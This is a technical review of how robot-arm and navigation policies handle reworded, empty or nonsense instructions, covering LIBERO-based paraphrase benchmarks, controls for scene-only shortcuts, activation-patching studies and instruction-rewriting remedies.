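| Agent | Friendly or novice | Professional or formal |
|---|---|---|
| NaVid | −13 to −18 points | −22 to −26 points |
| Uni-NaVid | −24 to −27 points | −31 to −36 points |
| ETPNav | −26 to −33 points | −37 to −40 points |

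A professional or formal rewrite lowers ETPNav from 56% to between 16% and 19%. In the same small real-robot trial as the masking test, a professional rewrite raised Uni-NaVid's step count from 25 to 55, and ETPNav failed again.

Rare words seem to cause the smaller part of the losses, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a "vocabulary gap". In their results, ETPNav already loses 26 to 33 points on the friendly and novice versions, which use simple clauses. It loses another 4 to 14 on the professional and formal versions, which they describe as full of rare synonyms. The extra loss for the other two agents is about the same. If the two pairs of styles differ mainly in vocabulary, rare synonyms and the way a tokenizer splits them account for well under half of ETPNav's loss.

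Something all four rewrites share must explain the rest, which could be the unfamiliar sentence structure, a change in length, or route information lost in the rewriting. Jiang and colleagues don't report checking whether the rewritten instructions still lead to the goal. They find that their corruptions do less harm to the shorter R2R instructions, and suggest that the meaning of shorter texts has less chance to drift. That would fit with lost information, but also with the agent having more trouble with long, unfamiliar texts.

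Two more tests would narrow this down. Llama could rewrite each instruction in the plain style of the original RxR speakers, without changing the tone, and the drop on those instructions would measure the effect of machine rewriting alone. As with masking, people could follow a sample of the edited instructions in the simulator to check whether they still describe the route correctly.

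## When a steady score means the instruction was ignored

A score can also stay steady under rewording because the policy ignores its instructions, and a few more tests can show when this has happened.

### How a scene can replace the instruction

Robot-arm policies mostly learn by imitation. Training adjusts the policy until its movements match the ones people demonstrated for the same images and instruction. In LIBERO-Object, each of the ten tasks has its own arrangement of groceries, and every demonstration with a given arrangement comes with the same sentence, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The arrangement alone therefore determines the task:

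P(task | scene, instruction) = P(task | scene) = 1

A policy that only recognises the arrangement of objects can match the demonstrations as well as one that also uses the instruction, so training doesn't require it to learn what "ketchup" refers to. Such a policy passes the standard test, which repeats the same arrangements with tiny shifts in position, and it would also pass any paraphrase test in those scenes.

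In LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, a policy that ignored the text and always carried out the same task would succeed only 10% of the time.

### Controls to run beside the paraphrases

Researchers can detect this shortcut by keeping the scene fixed and adding three other inputs to the paraphrases.

| Input | Policy that uses only the scene | Policy that uses the words |
|---|---|---|
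| Paraphrase | Does the original task | Does the original task if it understands the new wording |
| Nonsense, such as "xxx" | Does the original task | Has only the scene to go on |
| Empty instruction | Does the original task | Has only the scene to go on |
| "Pick up the milk and place it in the basket" | Picks up the ketchup | Picks up the milk |

Nonsense and empty instructions have no correct response, and these policies can't ask what the user meant. A person given a garbled note and one obvious job might do that job too. So an arm that fetches the ketchup when given "xxx" didn't need the text in that scene, but it might still follow a clear request for something else.

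The request for milk has a correct response, and researchers should record which object the arm reached for as well as whether it succeeded.

The empty instruction also provides a useful baseline. If SR is the success rate on the original task, the share of the instruction's benefit that survives rewording is

benefit kept = (SR with paraphrase − SR with no text) ÷ (SR with original − SR with no text)

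Suppose a policy scores 95% with the original instruction, 90% with paraphrases and 88% with no text. With paraphrases it keeps 95% of its original score, but only 2 of the 7 points that the instruction added, or 29%. If it scored 95% with no text, the instruction would add nothing, so the formula would divide by zero and a paraphrase test in that scene could not measure understanding.

### What arms do with meaningless text

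In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx". The arm followed nearly the same path as before and went to grasp the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood, and when they put alphabet soup in its place, it took the soup. These are qualitative cases, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

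The *LIBERO-Plus* researchers ran OpenVLA-OFT with an empty instruction. Its success rate on LIBERO-Object stayed largely unchanged.

In both results, the scene alone determines the task. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), a different team from NavTrust's, provide the best comparison across suites in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. In one condition, they replaced the instruction with a sentence built from random words, such as a statement that one object is resting next to another, and still scored the models on the original task. The table gives success rates with the original instruction, then with a random sentence.

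| Suite | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% → 66.4% | 97.7% → 53.2% | 98.2% → 37.4% | 98.5% → 75.2% |
| Object | 98.2% → 64.9% | 98.5% → 52.8% | 100.0% → 87.0% | 99.6% → 49.2% |
| Goal | 98.0% → 11.7% | 97.5% → 4.0% | 97.0% → 4.8% | 97.2% → 12.0% |
| Long | 92.4% → 78.6% | 94.4% → 59.6% | 95.2% → 47.6% | 98.5% → 79.8% |

On Goal, all four models fell to roughly the 10% that a policy would get by doing the same task every time. On the other suites, they often completed a task they had not been told to do. π0.5 did so in about two-thirds of its rollouts on Spatial, where its score fell by 32.4 points, or 32.8% of its clean rate. Jiang, Cao and colleagues print the relative loss beside each success rate, and it is easy to mistake for the loss in points.

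The text also affected the models' scores outside Goal, which would otherwise have stayed near 98%. A strange sentence might disrupt a policy even when the scene contains all the information the policy needs. Some of the random sentences are also commands, and the word list includes "milk" and "soup", so a few may have directed the arm to a real object on the table.

The same pattern appeared in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. When given random sentences as instructions, the four models kept between 55% and 70% of their clean success in the benchmark's standard scenes.

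These results cast doubt on the statement in *LIBERO-Plus* that an empty instruction significantly degraded performance only on the Long suite. OpenVLA-OFT should also have lost most of its successes on Goal, unless slight differences in the starting images revealed the task.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues also tried replacing only the nouns, and π0.5 still succeeded 96.6% of the time on Object and 81.5% on Goal. These scores may make nouns seem less important than they are, because the 45 words that the program looked for do not include "ketchup", "milk" or "stove". Going by that list, at least five of the ten Object instructions kept the full name of their target and "turn on the stove" did not change at all, so the random sentences are better evidence.

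### A valid request for another object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested whether a policy would obey a clear request that conflicts with the scene. They changed the instruction to name a different object from the same LIBERO-Object arrangement. The new object was visible, within reach and present in the training data. They recorded which object the arm committed to approaching or handling, and whether it completed the task.

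| Setting and model | Went for the original object | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 86.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 80.8% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

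Each arrangement has six objects, so an arm choosing at random would go for the requested one about 17% of the time. All four models went for it less often than that. They strongly favoured the object paired with the scene in training and usually completed the original task, at rates from 69.5% for π0.5 to 95.0% for FastWAM.

The real-robot trials used six arrangements of the same six objects, so a model could identify the task from the objects' positions but not from which objects were present. The results closely match the simulation. The published percentages are all consistent with 120 trials per model, which would be four for each of the 30 combinations of arrangement and new request. If that is right, chance cannot explain a gap as large as the one between 80.8% and 10.8%.

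An arm that had learned only one path per arrangement would also fail this test, even if it had identified the milk correctly. Zhou and colleagues give some reason to suspect this problem. When they moved the target object from its usual place, success for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond a shift of about 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 succeeded only up to about 0.4. Both faults produce the same behaviour, but they need different remedies, because better language training would not help an arm that cannot reach for the milk in its new position.

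*LIBERO-Plus* reports a similar result with other models. Changing "alphabet soup" to "tomato sauce" in both the instruction and the success condition reduced success almost to zero. In the rollouts examined, the arm tended to carry out the original task.

*LIBERO-PRO* includes semantic edits, which reword the instruction, and task edits, which change the target object or action. Zhou and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 rollouts per task and found that success nearly collapsed under task edits, as it did when objects moved. The effect of rewording varied across models and suites. Task edits can also bring in a new set of objects, which tests vision as well, so they are a less direct control than naming another object in an unchanged scene.

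Zhou and colleagues describe the same three models as severely sensitive to minimal paraphrasing and, elsewhere, as apparently stable under instruction changes. They attribute the stability to overfitting. Both descriptions can be correct if the models were stable on suites where the scene alone determines the task and sensitive on suites where they needed the instruction to identify it.

Averaging the two kinds of edit hides this distinction. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the official *LIBERO-PRO* protocol, with 200 rollouts per suite and edit, and averages object, position, semantic and task scores into a suite mean. A policy that ignored every instruction could score 100% on semantic edits and 0% on task edits. If their other scores were equal, it would get the same mean as a policy that scored 50% on both, although only the second policy would ever complete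 the new task.

### The new name is still inside the model

The words might have failed to influence the arm because the model lost the information in them before it chose an action. Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. They averaged the vectors at the instruction's token positions and trained a probe to predict the object named in the current instruction. For π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, accuracy was essentially perfect before and after fine-tuning, both in simulation and in the real scenes.

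The result rules out a complete loss of the word, for instance through faulty text clean-up. But it is weak evidence of understanding, because the averaged vectors include those for the tokens that spell "milk". A probe could succeed by recognising the word's spelling even if the model did not connect "milk" with the carton on the table. Jiang, Cao and colleagues caution that the probes do not show grounding or any influence on the action.

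They found some evidence that the new name affected more than the instruction's own vectors. At each decision point of one successful rollout per model, they changed the text and computed the movements that the model's intermediate layers would predict. Naming another visible object shifted these predictions more than naming an absent one did, and random sentences generally shifted them most. However, the predicted movements did not necessarily shift towards the milk, and in the full rollouts the arm usually still took the original object.

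Fine-tuning may have weakened the name's influence. In the original π0.5, instructions that named the same object had similar internal vectors. After fine-tuning, the vectors in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene, although a probe could still recover the object's name. We would expect this pattern if the scene predicted the task during training, but the evidence is only correlational.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues also estimated that the instruction supplied 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's action generator on LIBERO, but only about 1.7% on RoboTwin. Yet random sentences lowered success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and RoboTwin, so this share is a poor guide to how much a policy's behaviour depends on the text.

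### Two policies with the same shortcut available

When the scene reveals the task, a policy can ignore the instruction, but it may still use it. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of policy on the same 28 simulated tasks, 16 for one arm and 12 for two. One was ACT, a small policy trained from scratch that receives the instruction through a frozen text encoder. The other was π0.5, which has extensive pretraining. They tested each with a paraphrase, no instruction, an instruction from another task and random English words.

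ACT's success rate hardly changed under any of the four edits. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered it by 0.28 on the single-arm tasks and 0.57 on the two-armed ones, while π0.5's fell by 19.16 and 24.0. Morgan and colleagues call these percent changes in the text, but their chart plots changes in unnormalised success rates, so the figures are most likely percentage points. The averages leave out tasks with a clean success rate below 10%.

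Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores its language input. They are probably right, because a policy that does as well with random words as with the right sentence can't be relying on the sentence. ACT would still rank first by retained performance. It also had higher clean success rates than π0.5, at 29.2% against 21.2% with one arm and 44.5% against 12.6% with two.

For two-armed π0.5, Morgan and colleagues also report losses relative to the clean success rate:

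| Language input | Relative change in success |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −63.6% |
| No instruction | −72.2% |
| Instruction from another task | −87.8% |
| Random English words | −91.2% |

They interpret the growing loss as a response to increasingly unfamiliar text. That fits the numbers, but the loss in the third row may partly come from the arm following the instruction it was given. An arm that tried to follow another task's instruction would fail the original task, and its score would fall if it was still scored on the original task.

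The first two rows are more worrying. π0.5 kept 36.4% of its clean success with a paraphrase and 27.8% with no instruction, so only about 12% of the instruction's benefit survived the rewording (8.6 ÷ 72.2). The corresponding figure for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal is about 70%, based on Kim and colleagues' paraphrase results and using its 11.7% score with random sentences as the baseline. The 12% is a rough estimate because the two-armed policy rarely succeeded even with the original instruction. Still, π0.5 did only slightly better with a paraphrase than with no instruction, which suggests that it had learned to respond to particular sentences more than to their meaning.

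Random words also lowered scores more than an empty instruction did. This may explain why, on LIBERO-Object, an empty instruction barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, while random sentences lowered the scores of the four models in *Encoded but Not in Control* by between 13 and 50 points. A control that uses only one kind of meaningless text can therefore misrepresent how much the policy needs the instruction.

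### Losses of 14 to 50 points, described as insensitivity

The first version of *LIBERO-Plus* describes models as "largely insensitive to language variations", but in its own results, ten models lost between 14.0 and 49.7 percentage points when a language model rewrote the instructions.

The description is partly a comparison with other kinds of change. Changing the instruction lowered scores by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest loss among seven kinds of change. Moving the camera lowered them by about 62 points on average and changing the arm's starting pose by about 60, while new backgrounds lowered them by 23. But this ranking does not hold for every model. Language caused the second-largest loss for π0-fast, a variant of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, and the third-largest for π0, at 33.2 points.

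The stronger claim, that models tend to ignore instructions completely, rests on the tests with empty instructions and changed targets. The researchers ran these tests after noticing that OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when instructions were reworded, or 14.0 for the version trained on all four suites. The tests show that policies can do without the text in some scenes, but not that they ignore it everywhere. A policy that always ignored the text would not lose 14 points from a rewrite, let alone 50.

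The apparent conflict probably arises mostly because the language score is averaged over the suites. LIBERO-Goal, the suite where the words matter most, supplies about a quarter of the language tests (410 of 1,537 in the final benchmark). A policy that recognised the task from the scene in the other three suites but failed every reworded Goal instruction would lose only about 25 points overall, close to the average loss that the researchers found. The real losses may not follow this pattern, but the average alone would not reveal it if they did.

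Results for the four-suite version of OpenVLA-OFT fit this explanation. The model lost 14.0 points on the *LIBERO-Plus* rewrites, which cover all four suites, but 32.4 points on LIBERO-Para, which uses only Goal. The suites may not account for the whole gap, because the rewrites also differ. Those in *LIBERO-Plus* are often harder to follow; one calls a plate "the flat surface used for holding food".

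The researchers also thought OpenVLA-OFT was unlikely to be matching keywords, because replacing object names with such descriptions hardly lowered its score. But that would also happen if the model didn't need the words in most of the test scenes. In LIBERO-Para, where it did need them, new object names caused its largest losses, as one would expect from keyword matching.

The abstract of the *LIBERO-Plus* version published in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, omits the earlier claim of insensitivity. It reports brittleness across all seven kinds of change without singling out language.

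### Two language tests, two rankings

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same six released models on the language part of *LIBERO-Plus* and on LIBERO-Para, three times each. On the unmodified LIBERO tasks, the six differed by only 1.58 points.

| Model | *LIBERO-Plus* rewrites | LIBERO-Para | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 91.1% | 82.2% | 8.9 |
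| Cosmos Policy | 89.1% | 70.5% | 18.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.0% | 75.7% | 13.3 |
| π0.5 | 86.0% | 71.3% | 14.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 83.9% | 74.3% | 9.6 |
| FastWAM | 67.0% | 51.2% | 15.8 |

Every model scored lower on LIBERO-Para, by 13.5 points on average. Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, fell from second place to fifth, and GR00T N1.7 rose from fifth to third. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.60, where 1 means an identical order.

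Wang and colleagues conclude that a single "language robustness" score would depend heavily on how researchers built the test. The gaps between the two columns support this, but the ranking evidence is weaker. Cosmos Policy beat Xiaomi-Robotics-0 by only 0.05 points on the *LIBERO-Plus* rewrites, less than either model varied from run to run. If the two had swapped places, the correlation would have been 0.77.

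Wang and colleagues say that only their runs of π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM follow the official protocols closely enough for strict comparison. π0.5 leads GR00T N1.7 by 2.1 points on one test and trails it by 2.9 on the other. Each gap is about twice the standard deviation of GR00T N1.7's three runs, so the reversal is probably real but small.

FastWAM came last on both tests, although random sentences on LIBERO-Object had affected it least of the four models in *Encoded but Not in Control*. A benchmark built on Object scenes could therefore have ranked it as the most robust of the four. Whether the policy needs the words in a given scene probably also contributes to the gap between the two language tests, but the difference in rewriting styles could matter too. Separate *LIBERO-Plus* language scores for the Goal suite would show how much the two tests' results still differ when both use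 scenes where the policy needs the words.

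## Where in the model wording affects the action

When a robot arm reaches for the wrong object, the tokenizer may have split a word oddly, the language model may not have matched the word to anything in the picture, or the part that produces movements may not have used the match. The rollout doesn't show which of these happened, but researchers can narrow this down by changing the model's internal vectors while it runs and measuring how its movements change.

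### Two routes from text to movement

π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 each combine a vision-language model (the backbone) with a separate action module. The action module starts from random numbers and turns them into a short series of movements in several small steps, a method known as flow matching. It has no access to the text itself, only to the vectors that the backbone computes from the text and images.

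In π0.5, the backbone and the action module run side by side. At every layer, the vectors for the planned movements (the action tokens) can use the backbone's word and image vectors, which also influence each other. The word "stove" can therefore affect the arm directly, or indirectly by changing the image vectors that the action module uses.

In GR00T N1.7, the backbone finishes before the action module starts. The action module has 32 layers, which alternate between cross-attention to the backbone's output and self-attention among the action tokens. A mask hides the text in half of the cross-attention layers, so word vectors enter at only eight layers (0, 4, 8 and so on).

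### Copying one layer's vectors between runs

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers of these two action modules that respond to the instruction. Their main tool, activation patching, works like this for a single moment of a recorded demonstration:

1. Run the model with the original instruction and save the vectors at each layer.
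2. Run it with an altered instruction and the same images, and record the error in the predicted action.
3. Repeat the altered run, but replace one layer's vectors with the saved ones.
4. Subtract the error in step 2 from the error in step 3.

The error M compares the model's prediction with what the human demonstrator did. If x₀ is the random starting point and x₁ is the demonstrated movement, the correct adjustment is x₁ − x₀, and M is the squared distance between that and the predicted adjustment. The effect of layer ℓ is then

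effect(ℓ) = M(altered run with original vectors at ℓ) − M(altered run)

Suppose the error is 0.50 with the altered instruction, and restoring the original vectors at layer 5 lowers it to 0.30. The effect is −0.20, so layer 5 carries information from the instruction that the action depends on.

This takes a new run for every layer. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that needs only the first two runs and one backward pass, which calculates how steeply the error changes with each vector:

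effect(ℓ) ≈ (original vectors − altered vectors) · (slope of M at the altered vectors)

The estimate is accurate if the error changes at a steady rate between the two sets of vectors. If the error has levelled off at the altered vectors, the slope there is near zero and so is the estimate, even when restoring the original vectors would remove most of the error.

### Five edits on 10,000 demonstration steps

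Wulff and Cangelosi sampled 10,000 time steps from 378 demonstrations of the ten LIBERO-Long (also known as LIBERO-10) tasks. They replaced words with synonyms ("bowl" with "dish") or more abstract terms ("mug" with "drinking vessel"), reversed directions ("left" to "right"), named objects not in the scene (such as a trombone), or removed the whole instruction.

Reversed directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both action modules, and an empty instruction also had a strong effect. Abstract terms and absent objects had fairly weak effects. In GR00T N1.7, replacing a noun with an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. The effects in this model were concentrated in about the first ten layers, and their peaks fit the pattern of which layers receive text. In π0.5, the effects appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. Wulff and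 Cangelosi treat the link between these patterns and the two designs as a hypothesis, because the models also differ in other ways.

The weak effect of synonyms is poor evidence that the models understood them. If "dish" and "trombone" change the action equally little, the model may be relying on the scene in both cases. Some of the synonyms were also doubtful, such as "boiler" and "kiln" for "stove", or "cabinet" for "drawer", although one task involves a drawer in a cabinet.

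A strong effect can mean that the model is following the instruction correctly. If a request is to put one mug on the left plate and another on the right plate, swapping "left" and "right" makes it a valid request for a different result. A model that follows the new request should depart from the demonstration, which counts as error here. Only about four of the ten instructions contain a direction that can be reversed, so this result comes from fewer tasks than the others.

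The approximation worked for GR00T N1.7, where its estimates correlated with exact patching at 0.946. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. The worst mismatches came from reversed directions at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14. The approximation gave effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but in exact patching the original vectors lowered the error by roughly 0.05 to 0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect, which would make a slope near zero misleading.

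The paper reports that π0.5 is slightly more sensitive to changed verbs and GR00T N1.7 to changed nouns, but this comparison is weaker because the π0.5 result comes from the approximation. The signs of the effects are also harder to interpret than their sizes. By the paper's formula, a negative effect means that the original instruction helped, yet the paper discusses negative effects in late layers as if the altered instruction had helped.

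### Why action error can disagree with success

The result for π0.5's verbs seems to conflict with LIBERO-Para, where new object names lowered success more than new verbs did. But the approximation was poor, and the two studies used different suites and measured different things.

All 10,000 steps come from successful demonstrations. In many of them, the arm is already moving towards the right object, so the image and the arm's position largely determine the next movement. The instruction may matter only at the few steps where the arm could still move towards different objects. A demonstration in this set averages about 267 steps. If all steps start with equal errors, and an edit doubles the error at the 20 steps where the instruction matters, the average error rises by only about 7%. In a rollout, the same edit could send the arm to the wrong object every time.

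A change in the robot's actions can also leave the outcome unchanged. An arm may take a different path to the right bowl and still succeed, or make a small mistake and correct it when the next image arrives. Both would count as losses if measured by action error. Patching is therefore useful for locating where the text influences the model, but only rollouts show whether that influence changes the outcome.

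### Hiding the words during a rollout

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked chosen connections during complete rollouts by setting their attention to zero. They ran 200 rollouts per suite for each condition. The table gives π0.5's success rates.

| Suite | No change | Instruction hidden from action tokens | Text and images kept apart in backbone | Kept apart, and all text hidden from action tokens |
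|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 96.0% | 97.0% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Object | 99.5% | 99.5% | 71.5% | 46.0% |
| Spatial | 98.5% | 100.0% | 77.0% | 70.5% |
| Long | 93.5% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 71.5% |

Hiding the instruction from π0.5's action tokens lowered average success by only 1.3 points, but results on the Goal suite show that the model does use language. When Shi and colleagues kept text and images apart in the backbone, success on Goal fell to roughly the level of a policy that ignores the text, even though the action tokens could still draw on the words directly. The instruction therefore seems to reach the action tokens mainly through image vectors that the words have already changed.

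Keeping text and images apart lowered success by an average of 56.9 points, but this overstates how much of the task information depends on mixing them. On Long, success fell to zero when the action tokens could still use the unmixed words, and recovered to 71.5% when they couldn't. Words in an unfamiliar internal form apparently disrupted the policy more than having no words. Random sentences were likewise more disruptive than empty instructions in the tests described earlier.

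Hiding only the start marker and the final line break from the action tokens cut success on Long to 57.5%, a much larger loss than hiding the instruction caused. This strengthens the earlier concern about missing line breaks in prompt templates, although hiding a line break inside the model differs from omitting it from the text.

OpenVLA failed every rollout when its action tokens could not use information from the prompt. The prompt places the user's instruction inside a fixed question, so the failures don't show how much the instruction itself contributed.

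### Restoring a goal without its instruction

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, extended patching to whole rollouts. They recorded vectors from π0.5's action module during one task, then copied them into the last two layers while the model saw a different scene and received a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts, the movements were closer to those of the recorded task. Random vectors of the same size gave a result near chance.

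Grant and colleagues conclude that the action module stores movements tied to positions in the workspace. But the last two layers are so close to the output that copying all their action vectors is almost the same as replaying the movements. The experiment shows that those layers contain the movement, but gives little evidence of how an instruction selects it.

In a second experiment, which is more informative about wording, Grant and colleagues replaced each LIBERO-Goal instruction with meaningless function words that took up the same number of tokens. π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 rollouts. They then calculated the average difference between the vectors for the true instruction and those for the filler. Adding this difference at every instruction position in one early backbone layer raised success to 113 of 150, compared with 6 of 150 for a random change of the same size and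 139 of 150 for the true instruction.

The change worked at layers 2 and 5, but an earlier pilot found no effect at layers 9 and 13, so π0.5 seems to take up the instruction early in the backbone. Similar edits restored the goal in three of the other four VLAs tested, but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

Researchers could apply this to paraphrases. Suppose the arm fails when told "Could you turn on the stove?" If it succeeds once the signal for "turn on the stove" is added, the paraphrase probably produced too weak a signal for the task. If it still fails, the extra words might be disrupting the policy in some other way. Grant and colleagues only supplied a goal where the text gave none, so researchers would first have to check that the edit works alongside a real sentence.

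### Four explanations of the same failure

If instructions fail because the tokenizer splits words into unfamiliar pieces, splitting the same sentence differently should lower success, and common words that the tokenizer keeps whole should be safe substitutes. The gap between "Pepsi" and "pepsi" fits this explanation. But capitals hardly affected the navigation agents, and unfamiliar pieces probably don't explain why ordinary rewordings such as "Switch on the stove" lowered success in LIBERO-Para. Token splits probably cause some of the striking single cases but not most of the losses on robot arms.

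**Missing vocabulary.** The model may have no usable meaning for a new word, either because it never learned one or because robot training erased it. If so, rare words should cause most of the trouble. ETPNav's success did fall further on rewrites full of rare synonyms, and π0 did worse on tasks with nouns absent from its robot data. However, all the navigation agents lost much of their success even on the simpler rewrites.

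Evidence from inside the models also counts against widespread erasure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) took ten output vectors from each layer of π0 and of the vision-language model it started from, and listed the words each vector favoured most. Recognisable patterns of meaning were about as common in both models. Further fine-tuning of the related π0-FAST mainly changed the tokens that stand for movements.

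Häon and colleagues also found that word meanings can still affect movement. Strengthening neurons associated with "fast" made OpenVLA's arm move about 28% further on average than strengthening those associated with "slow". This makes a general loss of word meanings unlikely, though it doesn't show that "cooker" leads the arm to the stove. Freezing π0.5's backbone didn't help with paraphrases either, but that policy was weak from the start.

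**Memorised phrasings.** Fine-tuning may have linked particular sentences to particular movements. If so, harmless additions should lower success, mainly on tasks from fine-tuning. Adding "carefully" lowered success in LIBERO-Para, and Watts and Cui's one-word edits mattered in 44% of pairs on fine-tuned tasks, against 5% on others. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" before the task description, π0.5 still did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts, perhaps because the familiar words were enough to trigger it.

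Training on several phrasings did not fully protect π0, however. Navigation agents, which train on many people's descriptions, also succeeded less often when the tone changed, though those rewrites may have left out parts of the route. Memorised phrasings explain the robot-arm results on LIBERO better than the first two explanations do, which is unsurprising given that each task has only one sentence.

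The model may have **weak grounding**, meaning that it represents a word without using it to choose the matching object. It should then fail even with familiar wording if the scene suggests a different task. Robot arms failed this way when they took the usual object instead of the one requested, although probes could still recover the requested name from the models' vectors. Synonyms and absent objects also had similar effects in GR00T N1.7, which fits this explanation.

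A policy with weak grounding can still track objects to some extent. When Grant and colleagues moved an object 10 to 15 cm on a real table, π0.5 went to the object's new position as long as they did not alter the model's internal vectors. StreamVLN also chose correctly at most forks in *NavBind*. Weak grounding alone doesn't explain why π0.5 succeeds on nearly every LIBERO-Goal rollout with the original sentence but on far fewer with a paraphrase. The original sentence does select the task there, perhaps as a label, so weak grounding and memorised phrasings probably combine to cause the drop.

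### Experiments that would separate them

Each test below changes one suspected cause and keeps the others as constant as possible.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Token splits | Split the words of the original sentence into smaller pieces. Separately, substitute common synonyms that stay whole. | The new splits lower success, but the synonyms do not. |
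| Missing vocabulary | Show the backbone the scene and test which object it matches to each new name, before and after robot training. | It picks the wrong object for the same names that make the arm fail. |
| Memorised phrasings | Fine-tune two copies on the same demonstrations, one with a single sentence per task and one with twenty that keep the object names. Test both on new sentence forms with those names. | The copy with twenty sentences loses much less success. |
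| Weak grounding | Keep the original sentence, but swap two objects that the arm can already pick up from either place. | The arm goes to the old position and takes the wrong object. |

The first test needs both parts because a policy that had memorised exact token sequences would also fail when the pieces changed, but it should then fail with the whole-word synonyms too. In the last test, the arm must already be able to reach both objects in both places, or a failure could come from movement rather than language.

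The vocabulary test is the hardest to run after robot training, because the backbone may no longer be able to answer in words. Shi and colleagues warn that poor text output can result from losing the answer format as well as from losing grounding. Researchers could instead train a probe on only the original names to locate objects from the backbone's internal vectors, then test it on the new names.

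## Ways to reduce sensitivity to wording

If a policy has memorised particular sentences, engineers can reword each request as a sentence it handles well, or train it on more sentences. They can also change how the model combines the text with the image. Any of these methods could raise scores on paraphrases by making the policy rely less on the text, so a convincing test also has to include requests that call for different behaviour.

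### Cleaning up the text

Lower-casing instructions is the easiest remedy. For "Pepsi", it would have produced the same 44-point gain that Watts and Cui got by retyping the name in lower case.

Engineers should not start lowercasing instructions after training if the policy's encoder was trained on sentences with capitals, because the model would then receive text unlike its training data.

Lower-casing instructions removes emphasis and occasionally meaning. "The Polish plate" becomes "the polish plate", and "bin A" becomes identical to "bin a". But instructions that ask for different things nearly always differ in at least one word too, and the model still receives that difference.

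Lower-casing also leaves typing errors and new words in place. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found that typing errors and odd capitals lowered the original OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial by 28.8 points. They did not separate the two effects, so it is unclear how much of that loss lower-casing would recover. A spelling corrector could recover more, but it might replace a rare name such as "hob" with a more common word.

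### A language model that rewrites routes

A rewriter replaces the user's sentence with one that should suit the policy better. The strictest kind picks the closest sentence from the training set. Li and colleagues found that this failed for a quarter of the restructured LIBERO-Spatial instructions, although there were only ten sentences to choose from. This kind of rewriter also can't pass on a request that isn't in the training set. If the set contains "turn on the stove" but not "turn off the stove", a user who asks for the stove to be turned off may well have it turned on.

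Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model, to rewrite navigation instructions in the style of the standard datasets and remove unsafe text. The model runs once per route, before the agent sets off. They compared it with OpenAI's o3, which they prompted but did not fine-tune. The table gives the gain in PRS on a subset of R2R.

| Agent | Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 | Prompted o3 |
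|---|---|---|
| NaVid | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Uni-NaVid | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| ETPNav | +0.32 | +0.20 |

These averages combine all the benchmark's instruction corruptions, including the misleading phrases. Jiang and colleagues report that o3 was better at undoing changes of tone, while Llama was better at removing attacks and restoring the standard style. Llama's larger gain therefore doesn't make it the better choice for a user who simply words things differently. The researchers don't describe the examples they used to fine-tune Llama. If those examples contained the same corruptions as the test, the gain could be smaller with real users.

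On the real robot, with a professional rewrite of the instruction, the rewriter shortened Uni-NaVid's route from 55 steps to 33. ETPNav, which had failed without the rewriter, reached the goal in 49 steps with it. As in the earlier trials, each condition has one reported outcome. Jiang and colleagues call the added delay negligible but do not report its length.

### Rules learned from scored wordings

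Watts and Cui built a rewriter around the habits of one particular policy:

1. They scored many wordings of training tasks. For eight simulated tasks, they ran π0 36 times per wording. For 208 tasks that they could not simulate, they compared π0's gripper commands with those of a human demonstrator.
2. Claude, a language model, turned the scores into 10 to 20 written rules, such as keeping "plate" instead of "dish".
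3. For each new request, one model reasons about the request and the scene image. Another model then applies the rules, and the unchanged policy receives the result.

The gripper score is a weak substitute for rollouts because its correlation with success within a task is 0.54. The best rules came from tasks outside π0's fine-tuning data, and Watts and Cui suspect that the weaker score limited the other rules.

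They tested the rules on twelve tasks held out from the evidence. They report 228 evidence tasks, but 8 and 208 add up to 216, which is twelve fewer. They state that no held-out task contributed to the evidence, so the 228 is probably a mistake.

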